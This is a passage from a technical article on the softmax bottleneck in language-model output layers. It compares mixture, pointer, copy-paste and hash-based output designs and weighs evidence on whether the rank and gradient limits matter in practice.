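| Reranker partition | 18.69 | 101.1 ms |
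| Pointer network | 18.58 | 99.1 ms |
| Context partition | 18.48 | 94.8 ms |
| Last three combined | 18.43 | 119.9 ms |

The context partition is better and faster than the mixture. It also does at least as well as the pointer network without using any earlier hidden states, so most of the pointer network's benefit probably does not come from attention. Chang, Yao and colleagues conclude that it comes from breaking the softmax bottleneck.

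That conclusion goes a little too far, because a second vector also gives the model an easy way to make every word in the text more or less likely at once. For example, after "I like tennis, baseball, golf, basketball, and", the standard layer ranks *tennis* first, repeating a word from the list, while the combined method ranks *football*, *volleyball* and *soccer* highest. This is difficult for a single vector because the right words surround the wrong ones in the embedding space, but no parallelogram is involved.

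Other examples are closer to the jester's sentence. In one, the speaker picks something up after a list of plates, keys, scissors, toys and balloons. The standard layer's top five words include *phone*, which is not on the list. The combined method's top four are *keys*, *balloons*, *plates* and *toys*.

### Copy-Paste Language Models

Chang, Yao and colleagues added their output layers to already trained models. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, trained models from scratch with a copy mechanism. About 60 percent of the tokens in their training text had already appeared in the preceding text and so could be copied.

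Their "copy-paste head" works alongside the standard output layer. One learned linear map turns the current hidden state into a query, and another turns the hidden state at each position in the text into a key. A softmax over positions converts the dot products of the query with the keys, divided by √D, into probabilities. A token's copy probability is the sum of these probabilities over all positions where it occurs.

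The standard layer also scores an artificial copy token, whose probability c determines how much the model relies on copying. One more key, the "sink", belongs to no position. If it receives a probability of s, the final weight of copying is λ = c·(1 − s), so the model can fall back on the standard layer when the text contains no suitable word. The two distributions are then averaged:

P(token) = (1 − λ)·P_standard(token) + λ·P_copy(token)

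Suppose that an exact parallelogram keeps the standard layer's probability at 0.25 for each of the four words. If λ is 0.9 and the copy head gives *king* and *woman* 0.5 each, each of those two words has a final probability of 0.1·0.25 + 0.9·0.5 = 0.475. *Queen* and *man* get 0.025 each.

Godey and Artzi compared this design with their own versions of the earlier ones in models with 135 million parameters:

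| Output layer | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Standard | 16.34 |
| Context partition | 16.25 |
| Pointer network of Chang, Yao and colleagues | 16.19 |
| Context partition, pointer network and reranker | 16.33 |
| Copy-paste head | 15.85 |

The older methods had to be adapted to training from scratch, for instance by leaving out the additional internal vectors, so the comparison may understate how well they work. Other ways of averaging a copy distribution with the standard one did almost as well as the copy-paste head, so the exact design of the gate matters little.

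In a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, the copy-paste head lowered perplexity from 9.17 to 9.06 on text like the training data and raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 62.5 to 63.1 percent. After further training on instructions, the model with the head averaged 26.4 percent on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tests, compared with 24.2 percent without it. Gains were larger in models whose attention reaches back only 256 tokens, but in those models the head also provides access to text that they could not otherwise use.

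These results do not show how much the parallelogram matters. The copy head also improved predictions for tokens the model had almost no tendency to copy, and a separate score for *king* and *woman* cannot explain that improvement. Godey and Artzi attribute most of the benefit to a better training signal for the earlier layers. They did not test sentences like the jester's, and the method does not directly help when the right words are absent from the text.

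### Tokens as sequences of codes

*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) replaces the output table. Fixed hash functions, which turn any input into a seemingly random number, give each token a short sequence of codes. For example, *cat* might be 12, 40, 56. The model predicts a probability for each code, and a token's probability is proportional to the product of its codes' probabilities.

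The aim was to save parameters. The vocabulary could grow from 32,000 to 48,000 tokens without making the model larger. A version with about 1 billion parameters also raised accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, from 30.4 to 35.3 percent, although it had 73 million more embedding parameters than the standard model.

In principle, the limit still applies to this design. Each code's logit is a dot product with a fixed vector, and multiplying the codes' probabilities adds their logits. The sum equals one dot product between two longer vectors, so the usual restriction would apply to any four tokens whose combined code vectors form a parallelogram. Such parallelograms may be less common because unrelated tokens share codes, but Xue and colleagues did not examine this.

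### Why the plain softmax remains standard

The mixture of softmaxes is slow because every additional softmax requires another pass through the output table. In GPT-2 Small, this table contains 50,257·768 ≈ 38.6 million numbers, compared with about 85 million in the transformer layers. Two more softmaxes therefore add about 62 percent to the multiplications for each token, close to the measured 55 percent increase in time. In GPT-2 Medium, where the table is a smaller part of the model, time increased by 27 percent. Training also requires memory for several scores per token instead of one.

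A larger model is usually a better use of the extra time these layers take. Multi-facet softmax closed 15 percent of the perplexity gap between GPT-2 Small and Medium, but it took 42 percent of the extra time that Medium takes. Its advantage over the standard layer also shrank from 2.3 percent in Small to 1.6 percent in Medium. The advantage of the combined method of Chang, Yao and colleagues fell similarly, from 2.8 to 1.8 percent.

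But the mixture's own gain did not shrink between these two sizes. Chang and McCallum also cite a 2021 study by Narang and colleagues in which the mixture was one of the few transformer changes that consistently helped. The main argument against the mixture is therefore the amount of computation it requires.

Overhead is a much weaker objection to the copy-paste head. The head adds 0.5 percent to the parameters of the 1.7-billion-parameter model and slows training by about 3 percent and each step of text generation by 1 to 4 percent. In timing tests with untrained models of 9 and 30 billion parameters, training speed changed by less than 1 percent. But the method dates from October 2026, and nobody has yet reported whether its gains continue above 1.7 billion parameters.

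## Whether the limit matters in current models

The softmax bottleneck could exist but have little effect if text rarely requires the distributions it rules out or if training compensates for it. Researchers disagreed about its effect throughout 2026, partly because they were answering different questions. An output layer may be able to represent the right probabilities even if training never finds the weights that produce them, and users may not notice when a model's probabilities are wrong.

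### Correct probabilities for the top tokens

The rank bound concerns the probabilities of every token in every context, but most text generators use only the most likely tokens. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, prove that even a random output table can give correct probabilities to a fairly large set of top tokens. They report supporting tests on random and trained tables, and question whether the bottleneck significantly limits language models. Their result goes well beyond Godey and Artzi's proof that two dimensions are enough for the single most likely token.

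A LessWrong post, *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026), outlines the construction behind the theorem. It starts with an output table of random numbers from a normal distribution and k tokens chosen at random. It then uses the shortest hidden state that gives each chosen token a logit of exactly 1. If every other token has a lower logit, multiplying the hidden state by a large number brings the probability of each chosen token close to 1/k. Most of the proof, which relies on some simplifying assumptions, shows that the other logits almost always stay below 1. Unequal probabilities need only a further adjustment to the hidden state.

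A rough calculation shows how large these sets can be. If the random numbers have a standard deviation of 1, the shortest hidden state has a squared length of about k/(D − k). The logits of the other tokens then vary around zero with that variance, and the largest of V such logits is about √(2·ln V) standard deviations above zero. It stays below 1 if k is less than about

D / (1 + 2·ln V).

For GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions and 50,257 tokens, this is about 34 tokens. For a model with 4,096 dimensions and 150,000 tokens, it is about 165. The jester's sentence needs only two. Any table, trained or random, has a maximum, because a hidden state with D numbers can set at most D differences between logits independently. Basri and Jacobs also derive bounds on this maximum.

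### Random sets and analogy pairs

The theorem covers nearly all sets of tokens, but the construction fails when the embeddings form an exact parallelogram. With the toy embeddings man = (0, 0), woman = (0, 1), king = (1, 0) and queen = (1, 1), the shortest hidden state that gives *king* and *woman* a logit of 1 is (1, 1), which gives *queen* a logit of 2. Multiplying this hidden state by a large number makes *queen* almost certain.

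When four tokens form a parallelogram, the logits of the chosen tokens determine the sum of the other two tokens' logits, whereas in a random table they give no information about the other logits.

A test on random sets of tokens would almost never detect this. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens contained 10,000 exact parallelograms, they would have at most 20,000 diagonal pairs, out of 1.25 billion possible pairs of tokens. A randomly chosen pair would be a diagonal pair at most about once in 62,500 tries. But the likely next words in a real text usually have related meanings, and related words tend to form parallelograms.

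The theorem therefore does not establish how well the construction works for *king* and *woman* in a trained model, which depends on the residual ε. For any four tokens in a random table, ε is about twice as long as an embedding. For typical analogies in word2vec, the cosines that Fournier and colleagues measured imply that ε is about 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as a word vector. If the output embeddings of current models have similar residuals, they are closer to the random case than to an exact parallelogram, and the construction would probably also work for most analogy pairs.

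### Toy networks that learn to output chosen sets

Even if a suitable hidden state exists, the layers before the output layer have to compute it. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* describes a small network trained to do this. The network has one hidden layer and far fewer dimensions than tokens. Its input is a weighted sum of vectors for a few randomly chosen tokens, and its output should give each of these tokens the same probability and all others almost none.

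It learned a method that closely resembles a Bloom filter, a compact way of storing which items belong to a set. Each item is assigned a few switches in a long row. Adding an item turns on its switches, and the filter counts an item as present if all of its switches are on. The filter never misses an item in the set, but it sometimes counts an item outside the set as present because other items have turned on all of that item's switches.

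In the network, each token's logit depends on how many of its switches are on. Suppose that the first four switches stood for royal, common, female and male, and that the set contains *king* and *woman*. Together they turn on switches 1 to 4:

| Token | Its switches | How many are on |
|---|---|---|
| *king* | 1 (royal), 4 (male) | 2 |
| *woman* | 2 (common), 3 (female) | 2 |
| *queen* | 1 (royal), 3 (female) | 2 |
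| *man* | 2 (common), 4 (male) | 2 |
| *table* | 2 (common), 5 | 1 |

*Queen* and *man* are false positives, and all four words get the same probability. If we write each token's switches as a vector of ones and zeros, king + woman = queen + man, so this is the usual parallelogram.

The trained network's switches seemed to be assigned at random, which prevented most such collisions. When a collision occurred, the extra token received about the same probability as the correct ones. By the standard Bloom filter formula, about 320 switches are enough to mark sets of 10 tokens out of 50,000 with an error in one set out of 100.

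This is evidence that training can find a good solution when the likely tokens form random sets. A language model's task is harder because its embeddings must also help it generalise from *king* to *queen*, and assigning embeddings at random would lose the similarity between the two words. The post's author also notes that there is no evidence that large language models use Bloom filters.

### Fitting the distributions found in text

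In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo tested whether a low rank is enough for real text. For a string that occurs many times in the training data, the empirical next-token distribution is the share of those occurrences followed by each token. A model that matched this distribution for every string would have the lowest possible training loss.

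Izzo collected about 84,000 strings of various lengths and frequencies from the Pile, the training text of the Pythia models. He then fitted two tables of numbers without a neural network, one with 2,560 numbers for each string and the other with 2,560 for each token, and multiplied them to get logits. This setup has the same rank limit as the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, but it doesn't have to compute each string's numbers from its text.

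The fitted tables came much closer to the empirical distributions than any trained model, including the one with 12 billion parameters. So the rank bound does not explain most of the models' errors on these strings. This counts against Yang and colleagues' hypothesis that natural language needs a much higher rank.

A weakness of the test is its small sample. It contains 84,000 distributions, while the models made about 300 billion predictions during training, so a larger sample might need a higher rank. Izzo points out that the strings in the sample occur about 254 billion times in total, but this repetition makes the distributions more accurate without making them more varied.

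Many of the distributions are also easy to represent. Their median entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 0.24, about the same as when one token has a 94% probability and another has 6%. Godey and Artzi's result implies that two dimensions are nearly enough for such cases.

For the parallelogram, the most important weakness is that the fit learned new token embeddings, so it could move *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman* out of a parallelogram if matching the data required it. Repeating the fit with Pythia's own output embeddings held fixed would avoid this problem.

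*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2026) gives some reason to think that the result would hold in a larger sample. Golowich, Liu and Shetty built tables of model logits for many combinations of an opening text and a continuation, keeping the 50 most likely tokens after each continuation. Low-rank tables approximated them well. In OLMo-7B, the approximation error fell with rank in much the same way when the table had 16 times as many entries. The pattern was absent before training and appeared early in training.

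But these tables contain the models' predictions, which may be simpler than the text. Low-rank approximations also keep the directions that matter most on average. A direction that separates *king* and *woman* from *queen* and *man* matters in so few texts that an approximation could omit it with almost no increase in its average error.

### Frequent strings with many continuations

If rank is not the problem, the models should do well on strings they have seen thousands of times, and they often do. The 12-billion-parameter model almost perfectly predicts what follows common templates and pieces of code. But among strings that occur at least 10,000 times, its error was larger where the next token was more uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

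One example is a string of Java code after which the next token begins a variable name. The string occurs 14,151 times in the Pile. The distribution of tokens that follow it there is about as uncertain as a choice among 310 equally likely tokens, while the model's prediction is as uncertain as a choice among 1,000. Turning one distribution into the other would require moving 79 percent of the probability to different tokens.

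As with the jester's sentence, the model has trouble when several tokens are right, but hundreds of possible variable names pose a different problem from two words at opposite corners of a parallelogram. The errors seem to come from something the training runs have in common rather than from chance differences between them, since Izzo found that larger models trained with different random starting values were closer to one another than to the empirical distributions.

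### The training signal that reaches the earlier layers

One possible common cause is how the output layer passes the training signal back during training. Godey and Artzi argue that this step loses most of the signal and makes training less efficient, though they did not study the errors that Izzo found. For each prediction, training computes a gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each logit changed slightly. The gradient's entry for a token is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if it was the correct one. Over many similar texts, this averages to the token's predicted probability minus the fraction of the time it was correct.

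The gradient has one number per token, but the layers before the output layer can affect the logits only through the hidden state. These layers receive the sum of all output embeddings, each multiplied by its token's entry in the gradient. That sum has only D numbers, so most of the gradient's possible directions cancel out.

The jester's sentence is an extreme case. Suppose that the four words form an exact parallelogram, that the model gives each a probability of 0.25, and that *king* and *woman* should each have 0.5. The entries are −0.25 for *king* and *woman* and 0.25 for *queen* and *man*, so the signal to the hidden state is

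−0.25·(king + woman − queen − man) = −0.25·ε = 0.

All four logits are wrong, but the earlier layers get no training signal. If the residual is short but not zero, the signal is weak. A model can therefore learn the right answer very slowly even when its embeddings permit it.

In ordinary text, the output layer removes much of the gradient but not all of it. Godey and Artzi report that it removes 95 to 99 percent of the gradient's norm, or length, in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models. The removed and remaining parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem the remaining part has 14 to 31 percent of the original length, not 1 to 5 percent. This agrees with the cosines of about 0.1 to 0.3 that they measured between the gradient before and after the removal.

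A random table would preserve about √(D/V) of the length, or 12 percent for GPT-2 Small, so trained output layers do little better than chance. The best possible choice of directions could preserve 50 to 70 percent of the signal. The loss shrinks as hidden states gain dimensions, so it should be less severe in the largest models.

### The experiment with 2 billion parameters

Godey and Artzi trained eight models to test whether the loss slows training. All had the same six layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, but a linear map added before the output table converted the hidden state to between 32 and 4,096 numbers, depending on the model. Each model had about 2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and was trained on 11 billion tokens of text.

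Models trained faster with each increase in the number of dimensions. The model with 4,096 dimensions needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the model with 32 reached after its full 11 billion, so it trained about 16 times as fast. Real models use far more than 32 dimensions, but doubling from 2,048 to 4,096 still raised the average benchmark score by 0.55 points.

These results show that a narrow output layer is harmful, but not that the gradient is the reason. Narrowing the hidden state also reduces the rank of the logits and changes how the output table can learn, so the experiment changes the model's predictions and its training signal at the same time.

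### A control for the backward path

Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated the two effects. In the control, the model computes its logits in the normal way and the output table receives its normal update. Only the signal to the earlier layers has a lower rank. The next table compares this with a narrower output layer like the one in the larger experiment:

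| Model | Rank kept | Added loss, lower-rank signal only | Added loss, narrower output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts bytes, 32 dimensions | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Predicts bytes, 32 dimensions | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Predicts bytes, 32 dimensions | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| Predicts tokens, 96 dimensions | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

In the last row, the weaker signal raised perplexity by 6 percent and the narrower layer raised it by 20 percent. The experiment with 2 billion parameters therefore probably overstates the effect of the gradient, although the effect is not zero. Removing directions that already reach the earlier layers does harm, but this doesn't show that adding the missing ones would help.

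Murugan also disputes that the rest of the gradient is lost. It never reaches the hidden state, but it does change the output embeddings. When he removed it from the embeddings' update, the byte model's loss rose by 0.63, more than in any row of the table.

The same is true of the parallelogram. In the example where the earlier layers get no signal, each training step still moves the embeddings of *king* and *woman* towards the hidden state and those of *queen* and *man* away from it. This lengthens the residual in exactly the direction needed for the sentence, although such sentences are probably rare.

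Murugan's largest model has only 2.26 million parameters and was trained on 1.23 million tokens. The experiment he criticizes used a model with 2 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as many, and roughly ten thousand times as much training text. However, his largest model has a realistic ratio of tokens to dimensions, at 85 compared with 65 for GPT-2 Small. His control is the better-designed experiment, but the larger experiment is closer to real training, and nobody has yet reported the control at that size.

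### Repeated tokens

The two sides also disagree about the invented language in which every text repeats one random token. Godey and Artzi count about 300 occurrences of each token in the training data for the largest vocabulary. Murugan objects that most of these are repetitions within the same text. Each text is 64 tokens long, so each token appears in only about five texts, and the model may have seen too few examples.

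He supported this with a simpler task in which each token has a fixed partner to predict. A small model got everything right with 128 separate examples per token, but only 26.6 percent right with two examples each repeated 64 times, even though it had the same number of predictions to learn from. In another test, he enlarged the byte model's output vocabulary from 256 to 4,096 with entries that were never correct, and the loss hardly changed.

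Godey and Artzi's October paper on copying weakens this objection. With a vocabulary of about 512,000, a standard model with 135 million parameters reached 34 percent accuracy on the repeated tokens, while the version with a copy head solved the task at every vocabulary size, so the number of examples alone doesn't make the task impossible. But the right answer is always to copy, so a copy head has the solution almost built in, and its success doesn't show that the gradient was the problem.

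### Evidence from the copy head

Godey and Artzi ran two further controls on ordinary text in the October paper. When they stopped the copy head from sending a training signal to the earlier layers, most of its benefit disappeared. In models that predict bytes, which have more dimensions than possible outputs and so no bottleneck, the copy head brought no improvement.

One would expect both results if the copy head helps by carrying a signal that the output layer loses, but both also have other explanations. Without a training signal from the copy head, the earlier layers cannot learn to produce hidden states that are useful for copying. Copying one byte also helps less than copying a whole token.

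Murugan had set a stricter standard two months earlier. A convincing demonstration would leave the model's predictions unchanged, send the missing part of the gradient back by another route, and train better than the ordinary method across tasks and sizes. The copy head does not meet this standard because it changes the predictions, and no other method has met it so far. Murugan tried several alternative routes, but none reliably beat ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate. Godey and Artzi's attempts to reduce the loss without redesigning the output layer all slowed training.

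### What a user would notice

A parallelogram in the jester's sentence should not affect someone who always takes the model's most likely word. Either *king* or *woman* can rank first, and both are good answers. The limit affects only which word ranks second and how the probability is divided.

With random sampling, the effect depends on which mistake the model makes. Sampling from GPT-2's probabilities for the jester's sentence gives *queen* or *man* 17 percent of the time, and a reader would notice that neither makes sense there. If a model instead gave *king* a probability of 0.95 and *woman* almost nothing, each answer would look fine. Someone would notice the error only by running the same prompt many times, for example to simulate how a group of people would answer a question.

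Longer texts probably make such errors rarer. Izzo found that, among frequent strings with many possible continuations, the 12-billion-parameter model's predictions were more accurate for longer strings, with a rank correlation of −0.70 between length and error. His strings had a median length of eight tokens, while people usually give a chatbot much more text. A chatbot can also avoid the problem by phrasing its choice differently, for example as "the first of the two", since nothing suggests that *first* and *second* are at opposite corners of a parallelogram.

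If the gradient loss is harmful, users would notice a model that is slightly worse or more expensive than it could be. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with a copy head and full attention reached the standard model's final loss 1.25 times as fast. The head also shortened the record time in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model quickly, by 11.3 percent. These useful savings come from training as a whole, and no one has traced any part of them to sentences like the jester's.
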